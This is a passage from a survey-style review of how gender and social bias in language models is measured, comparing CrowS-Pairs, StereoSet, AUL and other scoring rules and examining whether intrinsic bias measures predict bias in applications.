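Bias scores for generative models also change with the wording of the instructions. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 26 models the same multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes in ten prompt formats. The formats differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options were labelled with upper-case or lower-case letters. On questions whose text did not contain the answer, the bias score of one small Gemma 2 model varied by 21.8 points between formats, on a scale from −100 to 100.

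The ranking of the models changed too. Hida and colleagues compared the rankings from each pair of formats using a correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for questions the text left open, and from −0.09 to 0.71 for questions it answered. Adding four worked examples to the prompt made the rankings more consistent, with no correlation below 0.51.

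Wording unrelated to the task can also change the result. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, put "It's important to acknowledge that:" in front of two versions of an ethnic stereotype. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the version about Latinos without this opening, but to the version about Asians with it.

Some of this sensitivity may come from how testers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that the performance of generative models varied much less between prompts when another language model judged their answers than when a program compared probabilities or looked for an exact match. That result concerns general performance, not bias, but it may be relevant to Hida and colleagues' findings because they took the most probable option letter as the model's answer.

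## Why do sentence-pair benchmarks give different verdicts?

Sentence-pair benchmarks use sentences written by many different people instead of templates. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, and 50% is supposed to mean no bias.

The two best-known benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, often give different results for the same encoder, partly because they score different words in the sentence. Both appeared in 2020 and are still used, including on generative models. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) applies both, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) builds on StereoSet.

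### How the pairs differ

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers in the United States to write a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then copy the sentence, replacing that group with another. One gender pair is "It was a very important discovery, one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist" and the same sentence with "male". The benchmark has 1,508 pairs in nine categories, including 262 pairs about gender.

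*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group the same and changes the trait. In "Girls tend to be more _ than boys", the stereotyped option is "soft" and the anti-stereotyped one is "determined". A third option, "fish", tests whether the model scores meaningful sentences above nonsense. In another part of StereoSet, the model chooses a follow-up sentence, but comparisons with CrowS-Pairs normally use the fill-in-the-blank items.

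A model may prefer "soft" to "determined" whoever the sentence is about, because "soft" is the more common word. StereoSet can't rule this out because it has no matching item with "Boys" in place of "Girls".

### Which words each benchmark scores

BERT can't calculate a sentence's probability word by word from left to right, as a generative model can, so testers use a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). They mask one token at a time, take the log of the probability that BERT gives the true token, and add up the results:

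PLL(S) = the sum over all tokens w in S of ln P(w, given the other tokens in S)

Both benchmarks score only part of each sentence. CrowS-Pairs adds up the scores of the tokens that the two sentences share and leaves the changed words visible throughout. StereoSet masks and scores only the changed word, and if BERT splits that word into pieces, it averages their scores.

The two rules can disagree on a pair as simple as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The pronoun probabilities in this example are BERT's, from the first section, and the other probabilities are invented.

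| Masked word | Probability in "He is a doctor" | Probability in "She is a doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| He / She | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| doctor | 0.010 | 0.015 |

Adding up the logs of the relevant rows gives these scores:

| Rule | Words scored | "He" sentence | "She" sentence | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | the pronoun | −0.48 | −1.14 | He |
| CrowS-Pairs | "is", "a", "doctor" | −4.93 | −4.53 | She |
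| Full PLL | all four | −5.41 | −5.67 | He |

Under the StereoSet rule, a general preference for "he" counts as a preference for the stereotype. The CrowS-Pairs rule compares how well the other words fit given the pronoun, so it works much like the baseline correction in masked-word tests. Nangia and colleagues chose it because a common name like "John" could otherwise score higher than a rarer one like "Shaniqua" just because it is more common. But Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, point out that the rule hides any general preference for male pronouns.

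The CrowS-Pairs rule also counts the probability of every shared word. In "John ran into his old football friend", small differences in the probabilities of "into" and "old" could outweigh the difference for "football", the only shared word with an obvious link to gender.

### Scores for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT

These are the percentages that the benchmarks' creators published. The StereoSet figures are for the fill-in-the-blank items in its test set.

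| Model | CrowS-Pairs, all | CrowS-Pairs, gender | StereoSet, all | StereoSet, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 60.5 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 61.2 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 64.1 | 57.3 | 54.4 | 53.6 |
| ALBERT, largest | 67.0 | 64.9 | not tested | not tested |

RoBERTa looks more biased than BERT on CrowS-Pairs as a whole and less biased on StereoSet. On the CrowS-Pairs gender items, the two models differ by only two pairs out of 262. A percentage based on 262 pairs has a standard error of about 3 points, so even ALBERT's 7-point lead over BERT could be partly chance.

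RoBERTa's low StereoSet scores may be due to a software problem. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) reran the StereoSet gender test in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. BERT scored 60.3, close to its original result, but RoBERTa scored 66.3. Both sizes of RoBERTa had originally scored about 54, which made RoBERTa look less biased than BERT instead of more. RoBERTa also preferred meaningful options to nonsense 89% of the time, compared with 72% to 73% in the original test. A gap that large suggests that the original program did not process RoBERTa's input properly.

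Meade and colleagues also modified the CrowS-Pairs rule to score the changed words, as StereoSet does. BERT's gender score was 57.3, almost the same as under the original rule, and RoBERTa's was 60.2. ALBERT's was 48.1, which is slightly anti-stereotypical and far below the original 64.9, but Meade and colleagues may have used a smaller version of the model.

### Scoring the sentence without masks

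Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, argue that testers should not mask anything. In their measure, All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), the model receives the complete sentence and the tester checks how much probability it gives each token at that token's own position:

AUL(S) = (1 / number of tokens) × the sum over all tokens w in S of ln P(w, given all of S)

A model can fail this test even though every answer is in the input, because an encoder's final vectors don't preserve the input perfectly. On CrowS-Pairs sentences, BERT's top prediction matched the input token 83% of the time and RoBERTa's 99.5%. A variant called AULA gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention.

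Kaneko and Bollegala have several objections to masking, one of which is that the models are bad at guessing the masked words. In StereoSet's blanks, BERT's top prediction matched one of the two options only about 2% of the time, which they believe makes the probabilities unreliable. This objection is weak, because many words fit a blank like "The chess player was _", and a tester can still compare the probabilities of two unlikely words. A better argument is that applications such as sentiment classifiers receive whole sentences, so masking tests the encoder under conditions that do not occur in use. Masking also removes information and changes the context for each word scored.

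They also suspect that masking favours groups whose names are common in the training text. To test this, they masked every token in the CrowS-Pairs sentences, leaving the model no content to use. RoBERTa still preferred the stereotype in 65% of the pairs that stereotype an advantaged group (such as men as chief executives), but in only 37% of those that stereotype a disadvantaged group. Without masks, the figures were 51% and 64%. The experiment shows that word frequency can create a preference, but it is weaker evidence about the CrowS-Pairs rule, which never masks the group's name.

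These are the gender scores under the original rules and under AUL:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, original | CrowS-Pairs, AUL | StereoSet, original | StereoSet, AUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 57.6 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 49.8 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 58.4 | 58.0 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| ALBERT, large | 56.1 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 64.3 |

Scoring sentences without masks removes BERT's measured gender bias on StereoSet but leaves ALBERT's unchanged. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the older scoring rules overestimate bias, but a lower score is not necessarily more accurate. Their main evidence is that AUL and AULA agreed better with human annotators about which pairs express a bias. The annotators judged only the sentences, so this agreement cannot show how biased a model is.

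### What counting wins leaves out

One of Kaneko and Bollegala's examples compares "Immigrants" and "Americans" in a sentence about people who are only good at jobs with little human contact. Under the CrowS-Pairs rule, BERT's scores are −33.84 for "Immigrants" and −31.72 for "Americans", so the less stereotyped version scores higher. Under AULA, the scores are −0.01 and −0.03, so the stereotyped version scores higher. The scales are not directly comparable, but the AULA difference is tiny, and it counts as much as any other.

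All the percentages in this section ignore how much more probable one sentence in a pair is than the other. A difference of 0.01 between two log probabilities makes one sentence about 1% more probable, and a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable, but both pairs count equally.

| Model | Prefers the stereotype | Prefers the other sentence | Score | Average difference | Average size of preference |
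|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 pairs, by 0.01 | 4 pairs, by 0.01 | 60% | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| B | 6 pairs, by 3 | 4 pairs, by 0.01 | 60% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 5 pairs, by 0.01 | 5 pairs, by 0.01 | 50% | 0 | 0.01 |
| D | 5 pairs, by 3 | 5 pairs, by 3 | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| E | 5 pairs, by 3 | 5 pairs, by 0.01 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Models A and B get the same score, although A has almost no preferences and B has strong ones. C, D and E all get the ideal score of 50%, but C has almost no preferences, D has strong preferences that cancel out, and E strongly favours the stereotype in half the pairs and has almost no preference in the rest. The last two columns distinguish all five models, and a tester can calculate them from the same data.

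Nangia and colleagues found that the models they tested, especially ALBERT, tended to favour stereotyped sentences by wider margins than they favoured the others. The percentages don't reflect the size of these margins.

Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random also scores 50%, so a model can seem less biased by getting worse at language. When they trained ALBERT further on gender-swapped text, its StereoSet gender score improved from 59.9% to 55.9%. But the share of items in which it preferred a meaningful option to nonsense fell from 89.8% to 77.1%, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

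StereoSet has a combined score that is meant to catch this:

combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

The language score is the percentage of items in which the model prefers a meaningful option to nonsense. For gender, the smaller BERT has a language score of 82.8 and a stereotype score of 61.2, which give a combined score of 64.2. A model with a perfect language score and a stereotype score of 67.9 would also get 64.2, so models with different levels of bias can have the same combined score.

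### What the sentence pairs measure

Even with a perfect scoring rule, a benchmark's results would depend on the quality of its sentence pairs. Blodgett and colleagues listed possible flaws, from spelling mistakes to comparisons between unrelated groups, and checked for them in 100 random items from each part of the two benchmarks. Only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items, 6% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items and none of its follow-up items were free of these flaws. One follow-up item meant to be about race, for example, starts with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon.

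Some of the flaws affect gender items. StereoSet compares "The mother was caring" with "The mother was mean". Blodgett and colleagues argue that the harmful stereotype is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which this pair can't test because both sentences are about a mother. One CrowS-Pairs item compares women with house burglars instead of with another gender. Another compares "Women are not hunters" with "Men are hunters", which changes both the group and the negation, so a model's preference for one sentence could come from either change. Nangia and colleagues had already found 23 pairs in their own data that did not properly isolate the stereotype.

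The audit found flaws in 97% of CrowS-Pairs items, but these items are not necessarily useless, because the audit's standard was strict and some flaws, such as inconsistent punctuation, may hardly affect the score. When Nangia and colleagues asked crowdworkers to validate 100 items from each benchmark, the majority accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items. The crowdworkers mainly checked for a recognisable stereotype, while the audit also covered whether the comparison made sense and whether the stereotype was harmful.

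Blodgett and colleagues also question the 50% ideal, since neither benchmark's creators balanced the pairs so that an unbiased model would score 50%. Nadeem and colleagues give an example from their own data that pairs the stereotype that a chef makes "delicious" food with the alternative "disgusting". Even a little information about restaurants should lead a model to prefer the stereotype.

### Repairing the gender pairs

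Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, revised the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs by hand. They removed unclear items and rewrote others so that the two sentences in a pair differ only in gender. For example, "Her mother was very nurturing/masculine" became two pairs, "Her mother/father was very nurturing" and "Her father/mother was very masculine". This left 223 pairs from StereoSet and 187 from CrowS-Pairs.

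They then used the full PLL to score all the pairs with BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and versions of them that other researchers had trained to be less biased. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly. The rank correlation was 0.33 with the original pairs and 0.45 with the repaired ones, so poor sentences explain only part of the disagreement.

The benchmarks also cover different stereotypes. Roles and behaviours, such as who washes the dishes, account for 53.5% of the repaired CrowS-Pairs items but only 22% of the StereoSet ones. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar divided the pairs into four types (personality, attitudes, roles and behaviours, and physical characteristics) and weighted each type equally, the correlation rose to 0.67.

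This suggests that a model can be more biased about some kinds of stereotype than others, and that each benchmark mostly reflects the kind it covers best. But the balanced scores are noisy, because only about 22 of the 187 CrowS-Pairs items concern personality or physical characteristics, and these now determine half the score. The weighting alone raised the smaller RoBERTa's CrowS-Pairs score from 60.3 to 70.0. Many of the models are also variants of the same encoder, so the correlations rest on less independent evidence than the number of models suggests.

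### Encoders in Dutch, French and English

In *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (July 2025), Strazda and Spanakis published a Dutch version with 1,463 pairs, 262 of them about gender. They started from machine translations reviewed by two native speakers, and they fixed some of the known flaws. For instance, both sentences in the Dutch hunters pair are now positive. They compared Dutch encoders with French and English ones, using the original CrowS-Pairs rule throughout.

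| Model | Language | All pairs | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTje | Dutch | 54.8 | 51.5 |
| RobBERT | Dutch | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| Multilingual BERT | Dutch | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| FlauBERT | French | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| CamemBERT | French | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| BERT | English | 61.5 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa, larger | English | 65.1 | 57.5 |

The English scores come from a revised set of pairs and are close to the 2020 results. BERT's gender score rose from 58.0 to 60.2, and RoBERTa's barely changed.

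Strazda and Spanakis conclude that the English models are the most biased and the Dutch ones the least. They also find RoBERTa-type models more biased than BERT-type ones, regardless of language. The table does not fully support the second conclusion, because the two Dutch models have the same overall score and the English BERT has a higher gender score than RoBERTa.

The comparison between languages is also uncertain, because the sentences, models and training texts all differ between languages. RoBERTa is the only large model in the table. The amount of training text ranges from 12 GB for BERTje to 161 GB for RoBERTa. This can't fully explain the different scores, because the English BERT was trained on about as much text as BERTje and has a much higher gender score. Testing multilingual BERT in all three languages would at least keep the model the same, but Strazda and Spanakis tested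 it only in Dutch.

The stereotypes come mostly from American crowdworkers. The translators adapted some of them, for instance by replacing Mexicans with Moroccans, but a Dutch model could still score low because Dutch writers rarely express these stereotypes. The model might have other stereotypes that the benchmark does not cover. Grammar also matters because French adjectives often change with a person's gender, which can give the model extra clues.

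None of the Dutch gender scores is far enough from 50 to rule out chance. RobBERT's low score is compatible with the strong preference for "he" that its developers found with templates, because the CrowS-Pairs method doesn't score the pronoun when it is the word that changes between the two sentences.

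## Do the measures agree, and do they predict behaviour in applications?

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet can rank the same encoders differently. This would matter less if at least one intrinsic measure reliably predicted how a finished system treats women and men. To test this, researchers usually score several models with an intrinsic measure, fine-tune each one for a task, measure the gender gap in its decisions, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation were close to 1, a developer could choose the fairest encoder before building the application.

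### The two most common task tests

The BiasInBios occupation test uses 397,340 English biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected from the web for *Bias in Bios*. They searched for lines that start with a name, followed by "is a" and one of 28 job titles. The classifier reads each biography without this first sentence and predicts the person's job. The bias score for each occupation is the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly minus the same share for men.

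One of the original classifiers recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would get a list even more male than the data. Deleting first names and pronouns from the biographies narrowed the gaps but did not close them, because other words, such as "husband", still give clues to a person's gender.

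*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a pronoun test of 3,160 sentences that mention people in 40 occupations. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". "She" refers to the farmer, but a system that relies on stereotypes will choose the nurse, because 90% of nurses and only 22% of farmers are women in the US statistics behind the test. If the pronoun were "he", the stereotype would lead to the right answer.

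In sentences like this one (Type 1), readers need knowledge of the world to tell who the pronoun refers to, while in Type 2 sentences grammar is enough. An invented Type 2 example is "The nurse treated the farmer and then billed her for the visit", where "her" must be the farmer because a pronoun referring to the nurse would be "herself". The bias score is the difference in F1, a measure of accuracy, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The best system of 2018, which used static embeddings, scored 74.9 on stereotypical and 47.7 on anti-stereotypical sentences of Type 1, and 88.6 and 77.3 on those of Type 2.

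WinoBias was designed to be difficult, so its gaps can be larger than those in ordinary use. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in a standard collection of news and other texts, the same system's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9.

### Five encoders and eight measures

Delobelle and colleagues compared five intrinsic measures with three task measures: BiasInBios, Type 1 of WinoBias, and a variant of WinoBias that compares male with female pronouns. They calculated all eight for multilingual BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of BERT.

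Three of the intrinsic measures apply the WEAT formula to vectors: SEAT, Tan and Celis's version with the word's own vector, and a version from Lauscher and colleagues that uses the first four layers. These correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.89, but all three correlated negatively (−0.14 to −0.49) with Kurita and colleagues' baseline-corrected score, which uses word predictions. Encoders that scored as more biased on the vector measures therefore tended to score as less biased on word predictions.

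The correlations between BiasInBios and the five intrinsic measures ranged from −0.80, for Tan and Celis's measure, to 0.47. Delobelle and colleagues say they expected negative values because BiasInBios gives more biased models a higher score. That explanation holds only if the intrinsic measures give more biased models a lower score, but WEAT effect sizes normally rise with stereotyping. On the usual reading, where a higher intrinsic score means more bias, −0.80 would mean that encoders with stronger stereotypes in their vectors treated women and men more equally in the BiasInBios task.

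With only five encoders, even this correlation could be due to chance. It would have to be beyond ±0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.99 to 0.28.

Delobelle and colleagues conclude that there is no tangible evidence of a relationship between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. They advise against vector-based measures, which depend heavily on the choice of template and vector, and recommend testing for bias in the application itself. For intrinsic testing, they suggest masked-word measures such as DisCo, which avoid the choice of vector. They make one exception, for Tan and Celis's measure, because it correlated well with BiasInBios. This exception has little support, given the sign of the correlation and the small number of encoders. Their general advice is sounder because it doesn't depend on any one correlation.

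### Hundreds of static embeddings

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided the shortage of models by making their own. They used static embeddings (word2vec and fastText), not contextual encoders, and changed how biased each one was. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, either stereotypical sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" or anti-stereotypical ones. The other moved the vectors of stereotypically linked words closer together or further apart after training. For each altered embedding, they calculated WEAT scores, trained a system that used the vectors, and measured the gender gap in its results.

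The clearest relationship was in English pronoun resolution, where WEAT scores for word2vec had a significant, moderate correlation with the gaps on WinoBias. With fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, there was no significant correlation. In English hate speech detection, the data showed no relationship overall. But for recall, the share of hateful tweets that the system caught, the correlation was positive when the researchers had altered the vectors and negative when they had altered the training text. In Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation for gender.

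They argue that contextual models are unlikely to do better, because these models add more layers and split words into pieces. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiments do not test it.

Part of the problem was that the two measures covered different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists taken from the task data. The correlations with WinoBias became moderate to high, while those with hate speech detection remained weak or absent. Even where the correlation was strong, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still had a WinoBias gap of about 0.1 (10 points on the scale used above), so a score of 0 does not prove that the application is fair.

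### Nineteen contextual models

Cao and colleagues studied 19 contextual models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and generative models such as GPT-2. They scored each model for each group and measured its bias as the variance of those scores across groups. The variance reflects how much the scores differ but not which group the model favours, so a model that favours men on one measure and women on another can still count as consistent.

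The table shows the correlations for gender. The first two tasks test toxicity classifiers by how often they flag harmless text that mentions a group. In the last two, the model continues sentences from Wikipedia and a separate classifier rates the result. The original CEAT lists contain pleasant and unpleasant words, so Cao and colleagues also tried lists of toxic and non-toxic words.

| Task measure | CEAT, original words | CEAT, toxicity words | Masked-word score |
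|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (Jigsaw) | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Hate speech detection (HateXplain) | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

Matching the words to the task raised all three correlations with toxicity, but only one became strong. The toxic words came from the Jigsaw data, so the correlation should have improved most for the Jigsaw classifier, but there it rose only to 0.04. The correlation of 0.91 comes from 12 models, because the others were unsuitable for generating text, and one or two models with extreme scores could account for much of it. The masked-word score's correlation of 0.54 also comes from 12 models and is not quite statistically significant.

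Cao and colleagues tried two other adjustments on StereoSet, this time for race:

- Using the same racial groups in both measures changed one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19 and another from −0.18 to 0.08.
- Using StereoSet's own sentences as prompts for the generated text changed the second correlation from −0.18 to 0.02.

They interpret these changes as support for aligning the measures. All the changes are in the expected direction, but none of the new correlations is distinguishable from zero (p = 0.56, 0.80 and 0.98).

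### Measuring on the application's own text

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* tested a different kind of intrinsic measure, called compression, based on how easily a probe can extract gender from a model's vectors. The score reflects how much shorter a description of people's genders becomes when the vectors are available. After the researchers reduced bias in models fine-tuned for a task, compression tracked many extrinsic measures, and much more reliably than CEAT did.

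This success depended on the text used for the measurements. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) points out that the experiment used the same dataset for the intrinsic and extrinsic measurements. When *Choose Your Lenses* used WinoBias sentences for the intrinsic measurement instead, r² fell to 0.025, so one measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the other. A tester who has the application's data can use it for both measurements, but could then also measure the application's behaviour directly.

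### What seven encoders can establish

The most recent evidence of agreement comes from Hosseinpour's master's thesis, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models* (April 2026). It covers seven encoders before and after fine-tuning for toxicity detection. In all seven, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women. After fine-tuning, the size of this false-positive gap matched two other kinds of measure.

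One was the gap in how well the classifier's scores separate toxic from harmless comments. Agreement here is expected because both measures come from the same classifier's scores on similar comments. The other was the career/family CEAT score of the fine-tuned encoder, which is more surprising because a link between men and careers doesn't obviously explain why the classifier would mistake comments about men for toxic ones.

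Hosseinpour used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of models and D is the difference between a model's two ranks. With seven models, the formula simplifies to 1 − (sum of D²) / 56. In the invented example below, the first two rankings agree closely. In a second measurement, model G moves from last place to first in the application ranking.

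| Model | Rank on association test | Rank on application gap | Application rank after remeasuring G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| G | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| **Correlation with association test** | | **0.89** | **0.14** |

A change in one model's score can turn strong agreement between measures into almost none. Such changes are realistic for CEAT, since BERT's career/family score fell by more than half on a different set of Reddit sentences.

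For seven models, ρ must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. At that value, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.97, so the true relationship could be nearly perfect or almost absent. An observed ρ of 0.3 is also too imprecise to be informative, with an interval from about −0.60 to 0.87.

The number of comparisons adds to the uncertainty. Hosseinpour calculated three CEAT scores at each of two stages and two versions of the StereoSet score, which gives eight intrinsic scores to compare with the gap in false positives. If none were really related to the gap and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would appear significant would still be about one in three. The career/family result is worth testing on a new set of encoders, but it is weak evidence that CEAT predicts behaviour in general.

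### Transfer in generative models

The strongest correlations come from generative models. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave WinoBias sentences to Llama, Falcon and Mistral models. For each occupation, they compared how often the model chose it as the referent of a male pronoun and of a female pronoun. They did this with plain next-word prediction and again with multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model.

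This differs from the encoder studies in that the intrinsic and extrinsic scores use the same formula and benchmark, prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the correlation is across 40 occupations *within* a model. The correlation shows that a model that links nurses with women before prompting still does so afterwards, but not that the least biased model before prompting remains the least biased.

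Their averages over all occupations allow a rough check of whether the measures predict behaviour in applications. A score of 0 means no bias. The prompts in the last column include three worked examples.

| Model | Next-word prediction | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 |

The smaller Llama model has the highest score before prompting and the second lowest afterwards. The rank correlation between the columns is only 0.4, although four models are far too few to estimate it well. The same data can therefore show that an occupational pattern transfers almost perfectly while the ranking of the models is much less consistent.

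*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) found that models' associations carried over little into their decisions. The study is about social class, not gender. It tested eight generative models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on Chilean surnames. Asked to estimate a person's status from a surname alone, seven of the eight gave significantly higher estimates for elite surnames than for common ones. The largest difference was 62 percentage points, in Gemini.

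The models then assessed invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared once with an elite surname and once with a common one, with otherwise identical evidence. In five models, including Gemini, the surname's effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three also showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the surname's effect on decisions was only 0.20.

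The correlation is weak evidence, as Abdullah X acknowledges, because its confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The decision effects also barely differed between models, which left little variation for any measure to predict. The results for individual models are more convincing. Gemini's strong association had almost no effect on its decisions, at least when the candidates had clear evidence of merit.

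Measures for generative models also disagree with each other. Asgari, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared seven measures on eight models and found that even measures of the same type often gave unrelated rankings. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased ?* (2025) also found that widely used methods ranked models differently.

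Measures reported to agree strongly can also differ widely in some comparisons. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, report a rank correlation above 0.85 between their vector-based measure and older ones. But their full results for Llama 3.1 8B include a correlation of 1.00 with one task measure and −0.94 with another. The correlations with task measures are all values possible when ranking only six items, so a few changes of rank could explain the extremes.

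### Why the correlations are weak

#### Too few models

The studies of five and seven encoders are too small to settle the question, but sample size does not explain the results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who trained hundreds of systems. Cao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.12 between CEAT scores and results for the Jigsaw classifier over 19 models. The confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.35, which excludes a strong positive relationship. This interval is probably too narrow, because many of the 19 are different sizes of the same model and so are not independent.

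#### Noisy measures

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the correlation a measure would have with itself if the tester repeated it under equivalent conditions. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 between them would appear as 0.44. Intrinsic scores may well be this unreliable, since Delobelle and colleagues found that even neutral templates can give conflicting results.

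The task measures are noisy too. When Cao and colleagues changed GPT-2's temperature, which controls how varied its text is, the share of continuations their classifier rated negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Noise makes a true correlation look weaker but does not systematically reverse its sign, so it cannot easily explain why Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a positive relationship when they altered bias one way and a negative relationship when they altered it the other way.

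#### Fine-tuning changes the model

Fine-tuning can overwrite an encoder's original associations or add new ones from the task data. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing intrinsic bias before fine-tuning did little to make two kinds of classifier less discriminatory. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) found in *Debiasing isn't enough!* that debiased encoders relearned social biases during fine-tuning, from both the training texts and their labels.

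The original BiasInBios experiment shows that the biographies alone can produce stereotypical gender gaps, without any pretrained model. One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers used only the presence or absence of words in a biography, and its gender gaps correlated at 0.85 with the share of women in each occupation. Two classifiers that started from pretrained word vectors had similar correlations, 0.86 and 0.82.

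Pretrained vectors still matter in some cases. On Type 1 WinoBias sentences, Zhao and colleagues reduced their neural system's gap from 21.3 to 7.9 points by replacing its word vectors with debiased ones. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) also found that reducing bias before fine-tuning can carry over to later tasks. Its method trained the encoder to be fairer on one or more related tasks, which may explain why it worked better than lowering an intrinsic score. Steed and colleagues found that simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data had little effect on a pretrained model.

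Overwriting is a plausible explanation for encoders, but it cannot explain the weak correlations in static embeddings, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the word vectors fixed while training each system. The finished application therefore used the same vectors they had tested.

#### Different things measured

The remaining explanation, which fits both static and contextual models, is that an association and a gap in performance are different things. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that the two can be completely independent, and they found no correlation between them across widely used language models.

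One reason is that a classifier may encode gender without treating women and men differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural classifier gave some weight to the word "women" even for occupations with little or no gap in true positive rates. Conversely, a classifier could recognise a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons because the women's biographies describe different specialisms, even if its word vectors linked surgery equally to both genders.

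The static results with matched word lists support this explanation. The correlation improved on WinoBias, where a link between "nurse" and "she" is directly relevant to a sentence about a nurse, but stayed weak for detecting hateful tweets, where such a link is much less relevant.

Even a task measure can miss the outcome that affects people. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans tested ten generative models on two tasks in which a system's predictions determine who receives an opportunity. Common measures, including the gap between groups' average scores, did not reliably capture the resulting disparities. In an invented example, a system gives two female applicants 5 points each and two male applicants 9 and 1. The averages are equal, but an employer who interviews only the highest scorer will choose a man.

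## How can a real bias be told apart from an artefact of the test?

A bias score can mislead because it would change if the tester repeated the measurement, or because it consistently reflects something other than bias. Psychologists face both problems when they test intelligence or personality, which nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach applied psychologists' methods to algorithmic fairness in 2021, and van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to language models in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*.

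A measure is reliable if differences between its scores reflect differences between the models rather than random error. It is valid if those differences reflect the bias the tester wants to measure. A benchmark of one sentence copied a hundred times would be perfectly consistent, but it would reveal very little about gender bias in general.

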